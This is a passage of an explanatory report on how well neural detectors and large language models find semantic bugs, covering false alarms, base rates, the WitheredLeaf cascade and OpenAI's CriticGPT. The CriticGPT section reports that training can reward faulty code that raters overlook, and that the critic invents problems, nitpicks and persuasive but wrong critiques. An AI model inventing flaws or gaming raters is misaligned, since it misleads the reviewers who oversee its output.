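# How well large language models detect semantic bugs in source code, and why they flag correct code

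## What a semantic bug is and how a bug finder is scored

A semantic bug is code that is valid in its programming language but does not do what its author intended. The program runs, often without an error message, and produces a wrong result. Programmers look for such bugs by testing and by reading each other's code. They increasingly also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models find many semantic bugs, but they also report bugs in correct code, and programmers spend time checking these false alarms.

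Much of the research concentrates on bugs caused by one wrong name. In a variable misuse, the programmer uses a valid but wrong variable, and in a function misuse, the programmer calls a valid but wrong function. Both are common. Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, collected 153,652 one-statement bug fixes from 1,000 popular Java projects. About 15% of the fixes replaced one name in an expression with another, and about 7% replaced the name of the called function.

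This short Python function contains one bug of each sort:

```python
import math

def boxes_needed(red, blue, per_box):
    """Pack red and blue pens in separate boxes. Return the number of boxes."""
    if red < 0 or blue < 0:
        raise ValueError("a count cannot be negative")
    red_boxes = math.floor(red / per_box)
    blue_boxes = math.ceil(red / per_box)
    return red_boxes + blue_boxes
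```

The line for `red_boxes` rounds down with `math.floor` but should round up with `math.ceil`, because 25 pens in boxes of ten take three boxes. The line for `blue_boxes` divides `red` instead of `blue`. The sentence in triple quotes is the specification, which states what the code should do. Without it, the first bug would be debatable, because a shop that ships only full boxes would want to round down.

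### Why compilers and tests miss it

A compiler checks that code follows the language's grammar and, in many languages, that each value has a suitable type. Here `red` and `blue` are both numbers, and both rounding functions take a number and return a whole one, so the compiler accepts the wrong names too. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) defines the variable-misuse task so that the candidates for a given spot are all the variables that could be used there without a compiler error.

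Python checks less than most languages because it determines types only at run time. *The Power of Types* (Chen, Hernández López and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a function uses `first`, a true-or-false flag, where it should use `last`, a stored item. Python reports an error only when it executes that line, though an optional type checker can catch the mistake beforehand. The same checker would report no error in `boxes_needed`.

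Tests do better if someone chooses the right inputs. With 20 red pens, 20 blue pens and boxes of ten, the function correctly returns 4, even though the test executes both faulty lines. With 25 red and 20 blue, it correctly returns 5 because the two mistakes cancel. The bug shows only with inputs such as 20 red and 30 blue, where the function returns 4 instead of 5. This may partly explain why *How is Testing Related to Single Statement Bugs?* (2024), a study of open-source Java projects, found no very strong link between one-statement bugs and the share of the code that tests execute.

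Research benchmarks have the same gaps. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a task of counting how often one string occurs inside another, for which even an extended set of tests never includes an empty string. Bugs can therefore survive for a long time. *WitheredLeaf* (Chen, Rong and colleagues, 2024) cites a call to `quote(query)` that should have been `quote(params)` and stayed in a public repository for about seven years.

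### What a language model does with the question

When a programmer pastes in a function and asks "is there a bug here?", the model receives the question and the code as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not run the function. It uses the specification, patterns from similar code in its training data and the names in the code, which most older bug-finding programs ignore. *DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) showed that names alone provide considerable evidence of bugs. In `boxes_needed`, the pairing of `blue_boxes` with `red` is a fair hint.

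A model can also write out, line by line, what the code would do with a sample input. This trace is also a prediction and can be wrong. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* that code models estimate program execution poorly, and they improved the estimates by training models on records of real runs. *SolidCoder* (2026) reports that on complex algorithmic problems models often "imagine" runs that differ from what the program does. This problem has largely disappeared for short programs. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), large models including GPT-5.6 traced teaching exercises with minimal mistakes. A current model could probably trace `boxes_needed` correctly, but it would still have to pick an input that exposes the bugs.

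Most studies that measure bug finding do not let the model run code. Coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and work through a task in many steps, can run code. However, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) observed in *PROBE* that the agents they evaluated mainly inspected the code.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a bug. Each function has one of four possible outcomes, depending on whether it contains a bug and whether the tool reports one.

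| | Function has a bug | Function is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool reports a bug** | 8 (bugs found) | 297 (false alarms) |
| **Tool reports nothing** | 2 (bugs missed) | 693 (correctly passed) |

Four measures follow from the table:

- **Recall** is the share of real bugs that the tool finds: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of correct functions that the tool flags: 297 of 990, or 30%. Some authors report specificity instead, which is one minus this rate.
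- **Precision** is the share of reports that are real bugs: 8 of 305, or 2.6%.
- **The base rate** is the share of the inspected code that contains a bug: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.

A programmer who checks all 305 reports will therefore find a real bug in about one of every 38. The same tool could instead be run on a different 1,000 functions, half of them buggy, with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

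| | 10 buggy functions | 500 buggy functions |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 8 | 400 |
| Bugs missed | 2 | 100 |
| False alarms | 297 | 150 |
| Precision | 2.6% | 72.7% |

The tool now looks useful, although only the mix of code has changed. Many benchmarks have exactly this mix, because they are paired: they hold a correct and a buggy version of each program. For any other mix, the general formula is

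precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

At a low base rate, false alarms make up most of the denominator. If the tool in the example found all 10 bugs, its precision would rise only from 2.6% to 3.3%. If it instead kept its recall of 80% and cut its false-alarm rate from 30% to 3%, its precision would rise to 21%.

The effect is well known outside programming. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the real cases. The false-alarm rate also set the limit on performance for Axelsson's own subject, software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson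 expected security staff to soon learn to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong.

The base rate of bugs is low, but it varies with the code the tool inspects. Karampatsis and Sutton found roughly one simple bug per 1,600 to 2,500 lines of Java. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites this as one buggy program for about 2,000 correct ones, but the original count was of lines. With functions of 20 lines, it comes to about one function in 100. The paper's own test data for variable misuse contain 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones, or about one in 180. Both figures are for code that programmers had already committed to a shared repository. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) conjectures that developers fix the vast majority of such mistakes while testing on their own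 machines, so untested code should contain more bugs.

Even much better tools have low precision when few programs are buggy. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) had six recent models review short programs. With corrected labels, the models flagged about 99% of the buggy programs and 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, precision is about 65% if one program in ten is buggy and about 15% if one in 100 is.

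Papers use similar terms for different quantities. Allamanis and colleagues report "false positive rates" of about 98%, meaning that only 19 of 1,000 warnings were real bugs. In this report's terms, that is a precision of 1.9%, and we can't tell from it how many correct functions the tool flagged. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses FAR for "false acceptance rate", the share of buggy programs that a model passes as correct. This measures missed bugs, not false alarms.

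### Where the labelled code comes from

To fill in the table, a researcher needs code already known to be correct or buggy. One way to get it is to insert bugs. Pradel and Sen automatically made small changes to existing code, such as swapping the two arguments of a function call, that probably made it wrong. This method takes little effort and can produce as many examples as needed. It also pairs each buggy example with its original version, which is one reason so many benchmarks are half buggy.

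The changes do not always create a bug. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns −1 when `y` does not occur in `x` and never returns anything lower, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` does not affect the result. Allamanis and colleagues found that their system had counted changes like this one as bugs, and the detector they trained on those changes then "repaired" harmless code.

The other way is to collect naturally occurring bugs, which researchers usually find through their fixes. Karampatsis and Sutton searched the change histories of their Java projects for messages containing words such as "bug", "fix" or "error", kept changes to single statements and discarded obvious renamings. They checked a sample of 100 changes, and 94 were real bug fixes. Such collections are harder to build and usually smaller. Allamanis and colleagues searched the accessible repositories of all 285,000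 packages in Python's public index and collected 2,374 small bugs. These collections also contain only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed.

Inserted bugs tend to be easier to catch than real ones. In a study by He and colleagues, a variable-misuse detector trained on inserted bugs was nearly perfect on a balanced test set made the same way. When they replaced the test bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. They then added a large amount of correct code to match the mix in real projects, and precision dropped to 3%.

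Mahmud found a similar but smaller gap when current language models checked code that describes computer chips. On the same 42 designs, twelve models missed 9 of 504 inserted bugs and 28 of 504 bugs that other language models had made while writing the code. The twelve models' false-alarm rate was nearly the same in both tests (21% and 22%), as expected, because the correct versions were the same.

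Labels that mark code as correct are less reliable than they look. Researchers who insert bugs have to assume that the original code had none, and Pradel and Sen explicitly state their assumption that most parts of most code are correct. Chen and colleagues, who reported the `quote(query)` bug, likewise treated their sample of ordinary functions as free of such bugs because the bugs are rare. Researchers who collect fixes use the repaired version as the correct example, but Allamanis and colleagues call those versions only "very likely" to be free of bugs. Benchmark authors often rely on tests, which have the gaps described above. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels.

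When a model finds a hidden bug in a program labelled correct, the finding counts as a false alarm. A few such labelling errors barely affect the measured false alarm rate of a tool that flags 30% of correct code, but they can account for a large part of the rate for a tool that flags 3%.

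## Small models trained on artificially misused variables

Between about 2018 and 2024, researchers trained small neural networks to find variable misuses, mostly on bugs they inserted themselves. These detectors are now obsolete, since programmers can ask general models such as GPT-4, which need no special training, to look for the same bugs. But the researchers chose every training example, so they could measure how the make-up of the training data affects false alarms.

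### How to misuse a variable on purpose

In the first version of the task, in 2017, Allamanis and colleagues inserted no bugs. They blanked out one variable at a time in C# code and trained a network to pick the right one from the variables that the compiler would accept there, about four on average. The network took the code as a graph, with links between neighbouring pieces of text and between successive uses of the same variable. It chose correctly 85.5% of the time in projects partly seen in training and 78.2% in new ones. The researchers then looked for bugs in places where the network confidently predicted a different variable from the one in the code. They checked a sample of the 500 most confident cases in two large projects and found three real bugs in each.

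This method judges each variable separately, so small error rates add up over a function. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019) tested it with their own network in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*. When every disagreement between the network and the code counted as a bug report, the system wrongly flagged 57.8% of correct functions. When they required 99% confidence, that rate fell to 0.1%, but the system located only 7% of the bugs.

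They therefore trained a network to judge the whole function at once. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Take a function from a public repository and assume that it is correct. Their source was a collection of 150,000 Python files from GitHub.
2. Pick one place that uses a variable and put in another variable from the same function, chosen at random.
3. Keep the original function as a correct example, so that half of the examples are buggy.
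4. Train the network to point to two places: the wrong variable, and a spot where the right one occurs. For a correct function, the first pointer should go to a special "no fault" position.

The first pointer is a probability distribution over the function's tokens and the "no fault" position. The network reports a bug when any token has a higher probability than "no fault".

Random replacement produces bugs of very uneven quality. Here is the line for blue pens in a corrected `boxes_needed`, with three of the possible replacements:

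```python
blue_boxes = math.ceil(blue / per_box)        # original
blue_boxes = math.ceil(red / per_box)         # a believable slip
blue_boxes = math.ceil(per_box / per_box)     # always gives 1
blue_boxes = math.ceil(blue_boxes / per_box)  # crashes: no value yet
```

A programmer might well write the second line. The last one fails the first time anyone runs it.

On artificial bugs, the network by Vasic and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 15.5%. It located 71% of the bugs, and for 65.7% of all bugs it also chose the right replacement. In the paper, "true positive" means a correct function that passes, the reverse of the usual meaning. In 2020, Hellendoorn and colleagues introduced a similar dataset and GREAT, a network that combines links from a program graph with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State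 Automaton Layer* (2020), half of the dataset's examples contain a randomly replaced name. When Chen and colleagues trained GREAT on this dataset for their 2024 study of type checkers, it reached 84.8% precision and 89.7% recall on artificial bugs.

In 2021 Allamanis and colleagues tried to make artificial bugs harder with BugLab, which trains two networks together. One learns to insert the bugs that are hardest for the other to find and fix. Besides misused variables, BugLab covers swapped arguments, wrong operators and wrong constants. On a test set of randomly inserted bugs, the best version identified the correct location in 81.1% of cases and both the correct location and the correct repair in 70.3%.

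### The drop on real code

All these scores were worse when Vasic and colleagues tested the network on bugs that programmers had made in company projects. They collected 4,592 functions that differed from a later version by a single variable, along with 41,672 other functions from the same files. The network located only 21.9% of the bugs, or about 1,000, and its false-alarm rate doubled to 32.7%, or about 13,600 false alarms.

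BugLab's best detector located 33.5% of the bugs in PyPIBugs, a set of real bugs that the researchers collected from Python's public package index, and fully repaired 26.4%. It did worse on these than on artificial bugs mainly because it had more trouble locating them. When given the bug's location, it chose the right repair 72% of the time, against 84.5% for artificial bugs.

The detector also often flagged correct code. It judged 53.8% of unmodified functions correct, but only 32.6% of the PyPIBugs functions after programmers had fixed them. A detector of the same design trained on random bugs judged 47.5% of the fixed functions correct. Training on BugLab's harder bugs therefore made the detector better at finding real bugs but caused more false alarms on fixed code.

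Allamanis and colleagues also examined why nearly all of BugLab's warnings on public packages were wrong. Most false alarms concerned constants for which several values are equally valid, such as the number of times a program retries a network request. Others involved two variables that refer to the same object, so swapping them changes nothing. The researchers could not explain a third group, which looked obviously wrong to them. These unexplained warnings differed between trained copies of the network, but averaging five copies raised the share of real bugs located only from 33.5% to 34.4%.

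### Why half-buggy training data causes false alarms

He et al. attribute the drop to distribution shift, meaning that the bugs in a detector's training code differ in kind and frequency from those in the code it later inspects.

The rarity of real bugs matters because a network learns how common bugs are as well as what they look like. Suppose some pattern of names is 20 times as frequent in buggy functions as in correct ones. In a half-buggy training set, 20 of every 21 functions with this pattern contain a bug, so a well-trained network assigns such a function about a 95% probability of being buggy and reports a bug. In the test set by He and colleagues, where about one function in 180 is buggy, the same pattern marks a bug only about one time in ten, so the network raises about nine false alarms for every real bug it finds this way.

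BugLab's training data had an even higher proportion of buggy code, with five buggy versions of each original function. *Neural Bug Finding* (2019) had already reported that the composition of the training data has a huge effect on a detector and that naive validation can be badly misleading.

### Retraining with real bugs

He and colleagues' remedy is to train the detector in two phases, starting from CuBERT, a network already trained on a large body of code. The detector first trains on a set of functions, half of which contain artificial bugs, to learn what to look for. It then trains on 626 real variable misuses mixed with 118,888 correct functions, close to the proportion in real projects.

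They compared this method with several alternatives on that test set, which contains 336 real bugs. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Training | Warnings | Real bugs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bugs only, half buggy | about 3,470 | 119 | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Artificial and real bugs in a single phase | about 1,430 | 81 | 5.7% | 24.1% |
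| Two phases, artificial bugs in both, realistic mix in the second | 59 | 21 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Two phases, real bugs and realistic mix in the second | 71 | 46 | 64.8% | 13.7% |

The detector in the first row flagged only about 5% of the correct functions, but these false alarms still far outnumbered the real bugs. Training on a realistic mix of correct and buggy functions raised precision tenfold, even though the bugs were still artificial. Training on real bugs then nearly doubled precision and more than doubled recall. But a detector trained only on the second-phase data reported nothing, because its 626 bugs were too few to learn from.

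The higher precision came with lower recall, and the final detector missed 290 of the 336 bugs. Other networks lost even more recall. The same treatment raised a graph network's precision from 1.3% to 57.1%, but the network then found only four bugs. The trade-off was much better for wrong operators, where precision rose from 9.7% to 52.3% and recall fell only from 49.1% to 44.0%.

He and colleagues varied the number of correct functions in the second training phase and computed average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds for raising an alarm. Average precision rose from 7.4 to 21.0 (out of 100) when the mix of buggy and correct functions went from even to realistic. A detector that had only become more reluctant to report bugs could have gained precision, but its average precision would have stayed the same because it would still rank the functions in the same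 order. However, the realistic mix also contained far more code, so some of the gain may come from the amount of training data.

They then ran the detector on 1,118 other GitHub repositories and checked 100 of its 427 variable-misuse warnings by hand. Fifty were real bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of 100 swapped-argument warnings, 80 were false alarms, mostly about functions specific to one repository that the detector had never seen in training.

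Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the mix of buggy and correct code. They had far more real data, about 33,000 fixes from public Python projects, and kept the training data half buggy throughout. Their detector, RealiT, trained first on up to 100 artificial bugs per function and then on the real fixes. The second step increased the share of real PyPIBugs errors it located from 30.9% to 44.2% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 33.4% to 29.5%. Its scores on artificial bugs got worse. Richter and Wehrheim interpreted this as the network forgetting patterns that had only helped it spot artificial changes.

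They argue that a mostly correct training set risks teaching the network to answer "no bug" by default, which would in itself raise precision and lower recall. The increase in average precision suggests that this is not the full explanation. Richter and Wehrheim do not report precision. If one function in 180 is buggy, RealiT's rates imply a precision below 1% both before and after training on real bug fixes. Its balanced training therefore suits a programmer who already suspects a particular function, while searching a whole repository needs training closer to the unbalanced version.

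When trained only on real fixes, RealiT had a false-alarm rate of 19.3%, the lowest in the comparison, but located only 16.1% of the bugs. The two researchers suspect that the other versions raised more false alarms because they were trained on artificial changes that are not really bugs, a problem Allamanis and colleagues had found with their own detector. In *How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector* (2023), the two researchers report improvements of up to 170% from real fixes and expect further gains from larger collections of such fixes. *Are Neural Bug Detectors Comparable to Software Developers on Variable Misuse Bugs?*, by Richter, Haltermann and colleagues, found that one of two detectors raised more false alarms than developers did.

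### What a type checker already catches

An optional Python type checker can catch some variable misuses without a neural network. Chen and colleagues measured how many of the bugs in the standard datasets such a tool reports on the exact line of the misuse.

| Bugs | Share a type checker finds |
|---|---|
| Artificial, dataset by Hellendoorn and colleagues | 19.6% |
| Artificial, training set by He and colleagues | 14.9% |
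| Real, code as written | 5.0% |
| Real, after the researchers added type annotations | 15% or 18%, depending on the checker |

Most of the bugs caught in unannotated code were variables without a value, like `blue_boxes` in the last replacement above. These make up a larger share of artificial bugs than of real ones, which is part of the distribution shift. Random replacement creates many mistakes that crash immediately, and programmers presumably fix most of these before anyone else sees the code.

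These easy bugs, which a type checker can find, inflate the detectors' scores. Chen and colleagues trained five networks on artificial bugs and tested them on real ones, with roughly 16 correct functions for each buggy one. Without the easy bugs, the precision of the best network, UniXcoder, fell from 31.7% to 29.9% and its recall from 34.5% to 33.3%. GREAT's precision fell from 9.9% to 8.8% and its recall from 26.6% to 25.0%. The losses were larger on 400 functions with added annotations, where the checker catches more bugs. GREAT's precision on those functions fell from 39.6% to 34.5%.

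Running the checker before the network increased recall by 2 to 4 percentage points on unannotated code. It also lowered precision by 3 to 4 points for the three networks pretrained on large code collections, because the checker added false alarms. On annotated code, the combination improved both recall and precision for every network. UniXcoder's recall rose from 41.6% to 50.5% with the better-performing checker, and its precision rose slightly.

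Finally, the researchers replaced the type-related bugs in the training set with other artificial bugs, so that the networks could concentrate on bugs a type checker misses. Recall on the remaining bugs rose by about one point on average, and precision fell by about half a point. Removing the crudest artificial bugs therefore did little to reduce false alarms. Half of the training examples were still buggy.

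## GPT-4 asked to find wrong names in Python functions

A general language model can look for misused names without special training. Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested type checkers, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-4 does this and then built a system around it to reduce false alarms. They released the study as WitheredLeaf in May 2024 and published it as LineBreaker at the software-engineering conference ASE in November 2025. They first called the bugs "entity-inconsistency bugs" and later "token-inconsistency bugs". Both terms cover misused variables and functions.

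Their opening example is the call `quote(query)`, which should have been `quote(params)`. In Python's standard library, `quote` makes text safe to use in a web address. It accepts any text, so the call runs with either name. When the researchers gave the code to ChatGPT, it found the bug but also reported others that did not exist.

### Three ways of asking

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of error using 66 Python functions with one inserted bug each and 66 that they presumed to be correct. The table shows three of their prompt experiments. The last two columns are calculated from their counts, and the final one assumes that one function in 500 has such a bug.

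| Prompt | Bugs found (of 66) | Presumed-correct functions flagged (of 66) | Precision in the test | Precision at one bug in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain question | 38 (58%) | 66 (100%) | 37% | 0.1% |
| Two rounds with filters | 39 (59%) | 19 (29%) | 67% | 0.4% |
| Suspect line highlighted among three random ones | 55 (83%) | 32 (48%) | 63% | 0.3% |

With the plain question, GPT-4 reported a problem in every presumed-correct function. Mislabelled functions cannot explain this, because if one function in 500 contains a wrong name, a sample of 66 most likely contains none. But some of the functions may have had other defects, and a plain question encourages the model to mention those too.

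The most important filter for such reports checks whether changing one name would fix the reported problem. Suppose GPT-4 reviews a corrected version of `boxes_needed`, in which both lines round up and each divides the right colour, and objects that the function crashes when `per_box` is zero. The complaint is reasonable, but fixing it requires an extra check, not a different name, so the filter rejects it. In the original version, replacing `floor` with `ceil` repairs the line for red pens, so a report of that bug passes.

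Two rounds with filters removed 47 of the 66 false alarms, and GPT-4 found one more bug than before. The filters therefore barely reduced recall, which suggests most of the original false alarms concerned something other than a wrong name. But the name filter can't reject every mistaken report. If GPT-4 wrongly reports that `blue_boxes` should be computed from `red`, the filter would miss the mistake because changing one name would "fix" the supposed bug.

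The samples are small, so with 19 false alarms in 66 functions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%. The difference between 38 and 39 bugs found is negligible, but the increase to 55 is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also inserted the bugs themselves, so recall on bugs that programmers make could be lower. GPT-4 is also an old model. The recent models that Farrag tested raised far fewer false alarms, though with different prompts and programs.

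### Distraction by unrelated code

Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's errors to distraction, meaning that the model tends to focus on code unrelated to the bug. A 30-line function contains many things the model could comment on, and only one is the wrong name. In the highlighting experiment, they narrowed the choice by marking the suspect line and three random ones.

The result is good evidence that distraction causes misses. GPT-4 found 55 bugs with the highlighting and 38 with the plain question, so it could recognise at least 17 more bugs when directed to the right area.

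The evidence that unrelated code causes false alarms is weaker. Highlighting produced about half as many false alarms as the plain question, but 13 more than the two rounds with filters. If unrelated code were the main cause, narrowing the model's attention should have helped at least as much as filtering its answers. Highlighting may have done worse than filtering because the model took the marking as evidence of a bug, much as a reviewer asked about a particular line expects to find something wrong with it.

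The highlighting experiment also depends on knowing which line is faulty. The researchers knew because they had put the bug there, but a programmer wouldn't. To use highlighting on unfamiliar code, the researchers needed another way to pick out suspect lines.

### Small models choose what GPT-4 sees

Their solution is a cascade, in which cheap models inspect all the code and pass only the suspicious parts to GPT-4. The cheap models are small language models specialised in code, and they work by infilling, which means predicting a hidden piece of code from the rest:

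1. Hide one name in the code, such as a variable or the name of a called function.
2. Ask a small model to predict the hidden name from the surrounding code.
3. If the prediction agrees with what the programmer wrote, clear that name.
4. If it disagrees, treat the name as suspect and send it to GPT-4.
5. Ask GPT-4 whether the suspect code really contains a bug.

For the faulty `boxes_needed`, the predictions might look like this:

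| Line with one name hidden | Programmer wrote | Small model predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `red_boxes = math.floor(___ / per_box)` | `red` | `red` | Cleared |
| `blue_boxes = math.ceil(___ / per_box)` | `red` | `blue` | Sent to GPT-4 |
| `red_boxes = math.___(red / per_box)` | `floor` | `ceil` | Sent to GPT-4 |

The first two steps are close to the 2017 method by Allamanis and colleagues, which flagged most correct functions when Vasic and colleagues counted every disagreement as a bug report. In the cascade, a mistaken disagreement only leads to one more GPT-4 query, which can still rule out a bug.

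The small models can therefore flag correct names, but they must not clear real bugs, because GPT-4 isn't given anything they clear. In tests by Chen and colleagues, infilling had a recall of about 99%, so it flagged almost every bug.

Infilling also needs no examples of bugs. A model learns it from ordinary code, so there is no need to choose a realistic mix of buggy and correct functions for training. But infilling can only detect names that look out of place. If both lines of `boxes_needed` used `math.floor`, hiding either one would leave the other as evidence for `floor`. A small model could then easily predict `floor` both times and miss that both lines should round up.

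The same thing could happen with old bugs in popular projects. Code models learn from public repositories, so a wrong name that has been public for years may be in their training data. A model that has memorised the faulty line would predict the faulty name.

### How each stage raises the share of real bugs

Each stage of the cascade clears some of the pieces of code it receives and passes on the rest. The precision formula from the first section gives the share of buggy pieces among the pieces passed on, which becomes the base rate of the next stage.

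Suppose that 0.2% of the pieces contain a bug and that the first stage has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so that it passes on 20% of the correct pieces. The buggy share of what it passes on is then

(0.9 × 0.002) / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.998) = 0.0018 / 0.2014 ≈ 0.009.

This stage raises the share of buggy code from 0.2% to about 0.9%. In a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, it would pass on 180 of the 200 buggy ones and 19,960 of the 99,800 correct ones. GPT-4 would then read only about a fifth of the code, which would save money. The researchers give GPT-4's high cost as a second reason for building the cascade.

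One such stage leaves more than 100 correct pieces of code for every buggy one. The table below shows what would happen if several stages had the same recall and specificity.

| After stage | Buggy pieces left | Correct pieces left | Share that is buggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 180 | 19,960 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 162 | 3,992 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 146 | 798 | 15% |
| 4 | 131 | 160 | 45% |

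Each stage misses some bugs, and after four stages 69 of the 200 are lost. With 99% recall per stage, only about eight would be lost, which is why infilling's high recall is important. High recall hardly affects precision, though, because precision depends mainly on specificity at such low base rates.

The table is calculated as if each stage did equally well on the pieces left by the previous one. This is optimistic, because those pieces are the hard cases. A small model may flag a correct but unusual name, and GPT-4 may then flag it too because it learned from similar code. To predict the result of a real cascade, researchers would have to measure each stage's specificity on the pieces that reach it.

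The plain question is useless for searching a repository. By the formula, a stage raises the share of buggy code only if its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate. With the plain question, GPT-4 found 58% of the bugs but flagged 100% of the presumed-correct functions, so real bugs would make up a smaller share of its reports than of the code itself.

### Results on 154 repositories

Chen and colleagues ran the full system on 154 Python and C repositories from GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars. It found 123 new bugs. The researchers judged that attackers could exploit 45% of them to disrupt what the program does.

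In Python, 23.57% of the system's reports were real bugs, and in C, 36.36% were. At those rates, someone would have to check very roughly 340 to 520 reports to find 123 bugs. The researchers put the precision of GPT-4 alone at 0.8%, which would mean checking more than 15,000 reports to find as many. But they calculated the 0.8% with the formula and did not measure it on the repositories, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. At a base rate of one in 500, the results with filters in the first table would give an even lower precision, about 0.4%.

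Even with the improved precision, the cascade raises about three false alarms for every real bug in Python. The trained detector by He and colleagues had higher precision but missed most of the bugs in a test with known answers. Nobody knows how many bugs the cascade missed in the 154 repositories, because no one has a complete list of them. Infilling's 99% recall is not the recall of the whole cascade, because GPT-4 can still dismiss a real bug that reaches it.

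The best outside check on the reports is how the projects' maintainers responded. The researchers submitted 69 fixes. Maintainers had merged 27 by the first version of the study and had confirmed or merged 41 by the published version. The second count also includes bugs that maintainers acknowledged without accepting the fix. The remaining 28 fixes were not necessarily wrong, since maintainers of public projects often leave proposals unanswered.

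## OpenAI's trained code critic and the bugs it invented

Chen and colleagues filtered the answers of an unmodified GPT-4, but OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model specifically to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, CriticGPT, which was built to help people judge ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT learns partly from paid raters who compare its answers, and training pushes it towards the kind of answer they rate highly, so when raters overlook a bug, they reward faulty code.

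CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, then writes a critique that quotes passages of the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, so a file in `/safedir_old` would also pass. CriticGPT quoted this check and explained the weakness. It then objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the question had not asked for any other kind of access.

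### People insert the bugs and grade the critiques

The training data came mostly from ChatGPT answers that contractors had deliberately broken. The procedure had six steps:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug. One changed `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which makes `n` separate lists, to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list `n` times, so that a change to one appears in all of them.
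2. The contractor describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checks that an existing critic model misses it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the broken code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description.
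4. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the inserted bug, misses other severe problems, contains a nitpick (a small, unhelpful complaint) or contains a "fake problem". A last rating covers overall quality.
5. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the overall ranking from the text of a critique.
6. They train the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

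The inserted bug gave the raters something definite to look for. They agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on answers without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests, probably because the ratings were noisier.

### What the critic caught and what it invented

The researchers tested CriticGPT on newly inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques. They could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

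| Comparison | Bugs in the code | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | Inserted | More than 80% |
| CriticGPT against a person | Natural | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| Person with CriticGPT against person alone | Natural | 60.4% |

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match even the version of CriticGPT without the search method described below. The contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library.

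The natural bugs favour the human reviewers, because a person had already found every one of them. They also showed that, without the search method, CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The same distribution shift hurt the small detectors.

The ranking changes for invented problems and nitpicks. People produced the fewest, ChatGPT the most, and CriticGPT came in between. The paper shows these rates in bar charts without printed percentages and describes CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high".

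Every program in both tests contained a known bug, so these rates are not false-alarm rates. The closest thing to a test on good answers used ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", though most of these were not programming tasks. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that it had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second rater judged such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore found real mistakes that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports did not uncover a serious one. In some of the 24%, a persuasive but wrong critique may have swayed the reviewer.

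### A bonus for every criticised passage

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and also the more likely it is to include a nitpick or an invented problem. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting with a search method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. The program forces the critic to quote passages and comment on them, samples 28 critiques or partial critiques per answer, and picks the one with the highest value of

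reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose the search produces four critiques of `boxes_needed`, the faulty function from the first section. The scores in this example are made up.

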